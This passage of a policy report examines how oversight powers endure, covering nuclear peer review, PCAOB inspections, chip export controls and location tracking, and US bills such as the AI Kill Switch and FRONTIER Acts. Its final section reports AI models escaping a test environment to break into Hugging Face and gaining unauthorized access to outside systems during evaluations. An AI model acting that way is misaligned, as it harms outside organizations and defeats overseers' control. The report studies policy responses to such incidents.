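Peer pressure did not always work. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sharply criticized the utility's top management, and the utility's chairman and president left in 1988. The industry's inspectors seem to have needed a government regulator that could close a plant. The inspectors also missed serious problems. Neither the institute nor the government had noticed that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid at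 Davis-Besse before workers there discovered the damage in 2002.

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators used the institute as the model for a worldwide association with similar peer reviews. AI companies could copy the institute too, since a disaster caused by one would probably hurt them all. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share operating details without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. Insurance would also put less pressure on them unless the law required them to buy it.

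### Six questions for a drafter

These cases, and the nuclear inspections that followed Iraq's secret program, suggest six questions to ask about a proposed power. The questions come from only a few cases, and other cases might suggest different ones. Nobody has measured how well the answers predict whether a power will last, and the ratings in the table are rough.

| Question | Audit inspections in China | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Additional Protocol |
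|---|---|---|---|
| Is the power in binding law? | Yes, in the United States | No | Yes, where ratified |
| Does the inspector have its own money and staff? | Yes, but the SEC controls the budget | Yes | Partly |
| Does action follow automatically from a trigger? | Yes, after a finding that access is incomplete | Partly, through insurance | No |
| Do inspectors use the power routinely? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
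| Does a party with influence gain from keeping it? | Yes | Yes | Often, but not in a country that is cheating |
| Would it have covered the original breach? | Partly | Yes | Largely |

**Binding law** keeps a power in force by default. Washington Monthly's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) summarizes research showing that laws are hard to reverse once passed, because groups organize to protect them and the public often comes to accept them. But Congress repealed the Medicare law within about a year, and Dodd-Frank's bonus rules never took effect. Drafters can reduce the risk that rules never take effect by putting the essential duties in the law itself. Patashnik and Zelizer cite evidence that Congress is more likely to amend laws that passed against strong opposition, so a weaker power with support from both parties may outlast a stronger one that passes narrowly. The nuclear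 institute has lasted 47 years without legal authority for its inspections, though it works alongside a regulator that has such authority.

**Money and staff** limit how far an inspectorate can use its powers. The PCAOB charges a fee, so it does not depend on Congress for money. In 2026, public companies were to pay $280.3 million of the fee and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to Newsfile. But the SEC must approve the total, and it cut the fee by 18.4 percent that year. Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’* explains that the SEC also appoints all five board members, approves the PCAOB's rules and hears appeals. Members serve staggered terms, which normally prevent a sudden turnover, yet the SEC named four new members at once in January 2026. A fee therefore gives an inspectorate little independence if one body controls both its budget and its leadership. For an AI inspectorate,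 the law could instead set the fee by a formula, such as a fixed charge per monitored chip, so that its income would grow with its work.

An automatic trigger spares officials from making the kind of accusation that keeps special inspections rare, which is why some AI treaty proposals include one. The China case is the best evidence that this can work. After years of failed talks, the PCAOB gained access within two years of a law that set a deadline. However, it still had to judge whether that access was complete. An automatic penalty shifts political pressure to the finding that triggers it, so the law should define that finding as precisely as possible. The PCAOB's three conditions for access are a good example.

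**Routine use** keeps inspectors in practice and makes a visit less of an affront, as with the IAEA's complementary access. The PCAOB included a mainland Chinese firm and a Hong Kong firm in an ordinary batch of reports dated December 2025, alongside firms from Spain, India and Australia. Even when a power stays in use, its effect can vary greatly depending on who is in charge. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, 76 percent of the penalties the board imposed over 23 years, by dollar value, came in the three and a half years when Erica Williams led it. That works out to about $24 million a year under Williams and a little over $1 million a year otherwise.

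Under its new leadership, the PCAOB posted no new disciplinary order from mid-January until July 21, 2026, according to Ho's *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January with Hong Kong audit firm* (2026). That order punished a Hong Kong firm that had skipped the required second review in all six audits at issue. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* shows that the board announced five specialized enforcement units in November, so it had not given up on enforcement. Inspection results can be ambiguous too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) casts doubt on whether a sharp fall in deficiencies at the four largest audit firms reflected better audits. The trend since 2022 would have brought the deficiency rate down to 17 percent, and the board had not explained why the actual rate was even lower.

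**An influential beneficiary** can defend a power after the public loses interest. Patashnik thinks a reform's survival depends more on organized groups than on its popularity when it passes, because these groups notice small changes that ordinary citizens miss. Nuclear utilities have a reason to keep inspecting one another. In the China case, the companies and the exchanges that list them benefit if the agreement survives, but they might prefer that inspectors overlook problems. For AI, the beneficiaries could include insurers, makers of verification equipment, and developers that already comply and want their rivals held to the same rules.

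**Coverage of the original breach** is a better guide to whether a power should last than to whether it will. A drafter can check coverage by marking the points in the breach's timeline when the new power would have given someone information or the authority to act. The nuclear institute does well on this test, because circulating information about the 1977 incident could have warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Audit inspections do less well. Inspectors can now examine and punish Luckin's auditors, but they review past audits and do not check a company's sales as it reports them. Inspections might have made auditors more careful without catching the fraud in time.

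### The case against locking powers in

A power that is hard to weaken is also hard to correct. This is a bigger problem for AI because the technology changes so fast. Patashnik suggests giving a vulnerable program at least a decade to become established. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, after ten years it would be about 1/59,000 of the original amount, and a fixed compute threshold would be almost useless as a measure of danger. Inspection methods also become outdated, even in auditing, which changes much more slowly than AI. Logothetis warned in June 2026 that the PCAOB could become obsolete unless it evolved over the next three to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Must Evolve or Risk Becoming Obsolete, Chair Warns* (2026).

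Strong powers can also be abused. A government that can stop a training run could use that power to punish a company that criticized it or to help a favored competitor. Inspectors with access to weights and code could pass them to an intelligence agency. Making inspectors independent of politicians reduces the risk of political abuse but makes it harder to remove an inspector who misuses the job. Even honest inspectors can spend their effort badly. Ho notes that some of the PCAOB's cases under Williams concerned reporting violations that had not harmed investors.

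### Sunsets, reviews and appeals

Drafters have three common ways to keep a strong power in check, and each one addresses a different risk.

| Safeguard | What happens if nobody acts | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power ends | Emergency powers that would be dangerous to keep | Opponents only have to block renewal |
| Scheduled review | The power continues | Thresholds and technical methods | Officials can ignore the review or use it to loosen the rules |
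| Right of appeal | The decision stands | Mistakes and abuse in a particular case | Delay, and no remedy for an outdated rule |

A sunset clause gives legislators a reason to re-examine the evidence, but each renewal vote is also a chance for the power to lapse. Suppose a power has an 80 percent chance of renewal at each vote. With a five-year sunset, it needs three renewals to last 20 years and has a 51 percent chance of getting them all. With a ten-year sunset, it needs only one, so its chance is 80 percent. Patashnik would save short deadlines for programs whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, such as dental benefits for retirees, and make programs with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible. Routine AI inspections have scattered beneficiaries, so by this reasoning they should be as permanent as possible.

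A short sunset makes more sense for emergency powers than for other enforcement powers. If a government could order every large data center to shut down, keeping that power too long might be more dangerous than losing it. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, limits emergency threshold changes to 30 days.

Scheduled reviews suit the parts of a rule that are certain to go out of date. The law could make the duty to admit inspectors permanent and have a technical panel revise the compute threshold every year. But the same flexibility lets new leaders relax rules they dislike, as the new PCAOB board set out to do with quality control. Requiring the panel to publish its evidence and reasons would not prevent this, but it would help outsiders judge whether a revision corrects the threshold or concedes to pressure.

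Appeals protect the company or person that an inspector accuses, and they can also settle whether the inspector has the authority it claims. On September 30, 2026, a federal court ruled for the PCAOB in a case brought by two anonymous auditors facing disciplinary proceedings, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026).

Delay matters more in AI than in auditing. If an appeal automatically suspended an order to stop training, a developer with a large cluster could finish a forbidden run before most courts had scheduled a hearing. The order would have to stay in force during the appeal. Because a wrongly accused developer would lose computing time, the law should require a decision within a few days and compensate the developer if the inspectors were wrong.

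## Chip export controls after smuggling cases

Unlike a treaty on AI training, US export controls on advanced chips are already in force, and smugglers are breaking them. In late 2026, a scandal over Nvidia chips in China prompted a new rule and helped move several bills through Congress. There was a similar export control scandal in 1987.

### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on a list of goods to keep from communist countries. Each government policed its own companies. In 1987, investigators in Japan and Norway confirmed that two companies had broken the rules in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg had supplied the controllers.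 The machines could shape large propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter.

Toshiba Machine got its export license by describing the equipment as a simpler model that the rules allowed. A former employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only after the US government supplied more evidence.

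The response then came quickly. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Within months, Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five, lengthened the export bans it could impose, and hired more licensing staff. Norway passed a new export control act in December 1987. The next month, CoCom's members agreed to enforce their rules more strictly while shortening the list of controlled goods. In 1988 the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. The Japanese court was more lenient, fining Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000) and giving two employees suspended sentences.

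The national reforms outlasted CoCom. Japan kept its stricter law and later extended it to goods that were not on any control list. CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and member countries no longer shared an enemy. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, lets each government decide for itself whether to approve a sale.

### How officials check chip exports

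The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the chip export controls. Exporters must work out whether a sale needs a license and, if it does, apply for one. According to Mondaq, BIS then considers who the parties are and how likely they are to divert the chips to China or to military use.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Under the license conditions published in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

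These promises are hard to check inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had nevertheless approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 sales to China.

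Outside China, BIS agents can visit a buyer for an end-use check, usually with the host government's help, but they see only what is there that day. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*. For most sales, the government depends on the seller's records and on tips. When records or tips point to a crime, the Justice Department takes over. By November 2026 it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

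### Intermediaries, subsidiaries and rented chips

Smugglers usually rely on an intermediary, so the first sale looks legal and a later owner sends the chips on to China. In one case, according to Epoch AI, prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a pass-through company. Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled in total, but Epoch estimates the number with simulations based on indictments and press investigations. It counts chips without a known owner separately.

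Chinese companies could also get around the purpose of the controls without smuggling, and some did so by buying chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there needs a license, wherever the buyer is located. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026), a source told the South China Morning Post that such purchases probably ran to hundreds of thousands.

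Renting was easier still, because a Chinese developer could pay a data center in Southeast Asia to run its training jobs without taking possession of a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. Since October 2023, BIS had banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not expressly mention rented computing power. Lawyers had good reason to think renting was legal, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export.

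### The allegations about Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, is suspected of smuggling chips to China. It became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and the Chinese company Alibaba was its largest customer, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, and Singapore's police opened their own inquiry.

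The case became a national scandal after The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026, that US intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's government dismissed the claim. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on November 12 and returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. The day he returned, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them.

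Nvidia had long denied that its most advanced chips were being diverted to China, but on December 3 its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had followed the export rules, had never knowingly diverted chips and could not control where its customers' customers sent them. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying repeatedly to justify chip sales to China.

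The table separates what the parties have conceded from what remains an allegation.

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers have moved Nvidia chips into China | Huang concedes it, and prosecutors have charged people in several cases |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under criminal investigation, with no charges announced; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Nvidia knowingly took part in diversion | Unproven; Nvidia denies it |
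| A Megaspeed subsidiary kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing | Reported by The New York Times; Nvidia says Commerce had given permission |
| Commerce handed over the case because Nvidia's lawyers intervened | The Times reported the sequence of events; Commerce says it followed proper procedure |

Nvidia's own inquiries provide only limited evidence. In December 2025 it said an internal review of Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that, according to Huang's testimony, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list six months before that announcement, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Reviewers who cannot inspect all the chips may find no evidence of diversion even if it took place. Huang said in December 2026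 that Nvidia still had no proof against Megaspeed and was investigating. Company denials can be false, as Japanese officials learned in the 1980s after Toshiba Machine lied about its own sale, but nobody has shown that Nvidia lied.

The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

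### The rule on foreign data centers

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to any foreign data center that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls.

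The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units (989 × 16), and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would take 38 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP but more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶. The limit would restrict Chinese developers' frontier training at any one site but still allow smaller jobs.

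Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes features that make the rule harder to evade. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A site that starts renting to Chinese customers after receiving its chips needs a license for the change. Sites already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Sellers also need licenses to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American.

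The seller has to do most of the checking. BIS expects it to keep records of how each data center screens customers, including whether a Chinese company directly or indirectly owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. As with the MIRI draft's rule on unverifiable chips, the party that controls the information loses business by withholding it. But records can be false, and the rule does not provide for inspections to compare them with the jobs actually running.

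Courts may also limit the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud computing. Congress never passed the bill, so BIS may lack the power to impose everything in the rule. BIS maintains that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023. It will take comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the terms.

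The new rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers, limited how many advanced chips each could buy without further approval, and extended controls to some AI models' weights. Chip companies and several allied governments objected. In May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which came 18 months later.

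### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of showing that they have not been diverted. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version he introduced would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The current version directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

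The bill had made progress before the Nvidia scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it earlier in 2026, and the Senate added its own version to the annual defense bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, shortly before Huang's hearing began, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the final defense package. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. In Kingdon's terms, specialists had a solution ready, and the scandal improved its political prospects.

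The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December. Both houses have to pass the defense package, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, but lawmakers can drop individual measures late in the process. In 2025 they removed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign with White House support.

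### How location verification works

GPS is a poor way to track chips, because its signals may not reach inside a data center and can be faked. Most proposals measure delay instead. A trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

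maximum distance in kilometers = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a server there in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometers. That rules out China, because the nearest part of southern China is more than 1,800 kilometers away. If the chip takes 20 milliseconds, it could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, so the test does not rule out China. The chip may still be in Malaysia, because congestion and indirect cables also slow signals. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the test excludes distant places without revealing an exact position. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light, so a quick reply is much stronger evidence than a slow one. However, even a quick reply does not establish the chip's location if someone has copied its secret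 key to another device.

A smuggled chip may never reply. Suppose an exporter has sold 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 1,000 of them offline, and 5 percent of the other 99,000 are silent because they are broken, in storage or disconnected for security. Only 1,000 of the 5,950 silent chips, or about 17 percent, are smuggled. Investigators would do better to look for clusters of silent chips. A visit is justified if, for example, half the chips sold to one buyer go silent at once.

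In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared chip-tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It reached a cautiously favorable conclusion and recommended signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections.

| Method | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Signal-delay checks | Stronger than the other remote methods, and cheaper than physical inspections as chip numbers grow |
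| Physical inspections | Feasible, and best used to follow up leads |
| Video inspections, mailed-in chips, inventory software and other location tools | Less robust than signal-delay checks |

CSET judges the cost "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic. It gave an early estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years. CSET's preferred system also includes inspectors, who have to travel.

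CSET expects tracking to generate enforcement leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it warns that serious shortcomings have received too little attention. One gap, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, is that delay-based checks show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has installed them. A smuggler who diverts chips at that stage may have disappeared long before the first check fails.

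A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a processor in Singapore may serve an American company or a customer with ties to China. Tracking could therefore expose a chip that someone has moved, but not one that stays in its declared location and is rented to a Chinese developer. The data center rule addresses such rentals, so it complements tracking.

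CSET advises BIS to let companies try different methods before it mandates one. CSET also wants a single body to track where every chip should be, even after several resales, which would address Huang's complaint that the supply chain is too long for Nvidia to follow. Under CSET's proposal, a certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia instead announced on November 30 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. This weakens the industry's earlier argument that tracking might not be technically feasible. But Nvidia profits from sales that the software might expose, and Fleet Intelligence covers only some of its customers.

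### Chinese objections

China treats tracking as a security threat. In the summer of 2025, it summoned Nvidia's representatives over American plans for location tracking and other alleged risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). When US lawmakers moved to add the chip bills to the defense package in July 2026, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

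Supporters reply that the Chip Security Act requires no hidden controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch, and does not stop a manufacturer from adding one. American agents have also hidden trackers in shipments, which gives Chinese buyers reason to wonder what else is in a server.

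The United States can track chips that are supposed to be in Malaysia without China's consent, but a treaty that limits AI development in both countries would require that consent. China could hardly rely on a system run by an American company for the US government, so both sides would need access to the landmark servers and a way to examine the software. Tracking could also make Chinese-made chips more attractive to Chinese buyers, and those chips would not respond to American servers.

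### Whether the new controls will last

The six questions about lasting powers give a mixed forecast. These ratings are again rough, and they assume the Chip Security Act passes in close to its current form.

| Question | AI Diffusion Rule | Foreign data center rule | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law? | Regulation only | Regulation, with disputed authority | Yes |
| Own money and staff? | No | No | No |
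| Automatic trigger? | No | Partly, when a data center will not answer questions | Partly, if exporters must report diversion |
| Routine use? | Never began | Yes, through sellers' checks | Yes |
| Influential beneficiary? | Few | Some American cloud companies | Makers of tracking tools |
| Would it have covered Megaspeed's alleged diversion? | Partly | Partly | Largely |

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a regulation is easy to undo when it has powerful opponents and nobody relies on it yet. One administration issued it in its last days, and the next abandoned it within four months without needing a vote in Congress. A later administration could drop the foreign data center rule just as easily. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government, but BIS would still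 have to enforce the rule.

An act of Congress would be harder to remove, as Japan's reforms were after 1987. But the Chip Security Act leaves Commerce to write the detailed requirements, and regulators can stall at that stage, as they have with the bonus rule Dodd-Frank required, which is still unfinished. Commerce could also choose the weaker option of inventory monitoring. Nvidia will still have much to gain from lighter rules after the public loses interest in the scandal. Trump has already said the country must "get back to making chips", according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*.

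For now, both parties favor tighter controls, and the Democrats who take over Congress in January plan further investigations. Under the data center rule, operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have licenses by February 17. Commerce's response to any that do not will be an early sign of how firmly it intends to enforce the rule.

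## Oversight of AI companies after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This breach of containment did not violate a legal limit on AI development, because the United States had none. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and promised stricter requirements on its models' behavior throughout their development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately and published their own report.

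OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting to look, and the two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the access. A duty to report incidents will therefore achieve little unless someone also looks for them.

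### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They cited the breach, but the posted draft of the bill is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face revealed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). In Kingdon's terms, Lieu and Moran had a solution ready when the problem became visible.

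The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The compute used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the system from running and shut it down. They would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.

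After an incident, DHS could order a company to restrict the system or shut it down. DHS would check compliance through audits, data from the system or an on-site inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

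The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Their effect would depend on the company's size. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so even the lower fine could exceed that. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and could afford to pay $20 million a day while it kept the system running. The bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to intervene, which might matter more to the largest companies than the fine.

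As introduced, the bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach. It counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. It also applies to companies based on the systems they offer to others, but the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both problems.

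DHS could argue that the test exclusion stopped applying once the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI could plausibly reply that the exclusion still applied. DHS could not easily fix this itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, but not the definition of a covered incident. Congress could fix it by limiting the exclusion to activity that stays inside the test environment.

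Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the AI Kill Switch Act, said that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the government could use its power under the act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

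Klonick (2026), a law professor, objects in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that a kill switch is meant for a machine that has become too powerful, whereas the breach exposed a company's poor containment. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. The two approaches are compatible, but the breach gives more support to Klonick's proposals, because a shutdown order can limit the damage only after someone has noticed the problem.

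In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day as Lieu's bill. The *FRONTIER Act* would give the Commerce Department broader oversight of frontier developers, including their internal use of models.

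| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | $500 million in annual revenue from a system that took over $100 million of compute | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for larger companies |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents during tests | Excluded | Mostly included |
| Reason for an emergency order | A serious incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
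| When an order ends | No set date | Within 45 days if provisional; after 90 days if final, unless renewed |
| Maximum daily fine for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million |

OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill, assuming the model exceeded the compute threshold. The bill lists loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident and doesn't exempt loss of control during tests. Its only exception for tests covers models that deceive their developer during an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.

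A 72-hour deadline would not have made the news public much sooner. OpenAI disclosed its role a day after linking its models to the intrusion, and Anthropic published its findings within a week. The longest delay was the roughly three months Anthropic took to find its earliest incident.

To improve detection, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a government-licensed outside verifier. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. It would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

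These verifiers would resemble financial auditors and share some of their weaknesses. Each developer would choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. The bill would also protect them from lawsuits over a disaster unless they had committed willful misconduct. Commerce could still revoke the license of a verifier whose clients turned out to be unsafe, so verifiers' strictness would depend heavily on how willing Commerce was to do so.

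The checks would also be slow to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once it issued the first suitable license, developers would have a year to hire a verifier. Even if the bill passed in January 2027 and Commerce met its deadline, verification might not begin until mid-2028. The rules could easily take longer, as many of the Dodd-Frank rules did.

Another provision would let the law's coverage shrink. Commerce would have to review the compute threshold at least every two years, but it could raise the threshold and not lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer might fall outside the law.

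Commerce could issue an emergency order to stop a company from training, releasing or internally using a model. It would need to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials might have struggled to show such a risk in July. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

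Commerce could renew a final emergency order every 90 days, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company could request a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30. That is a long wait for a company whose model is harmless, and neither bill provides compensation for a mistaken order.

### The dispute over state law

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that this provision quickly drew scrutiny from the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, while two technology trade groups supported the draft. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission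 on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The ban has no expiry date. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State attorneys general could still receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

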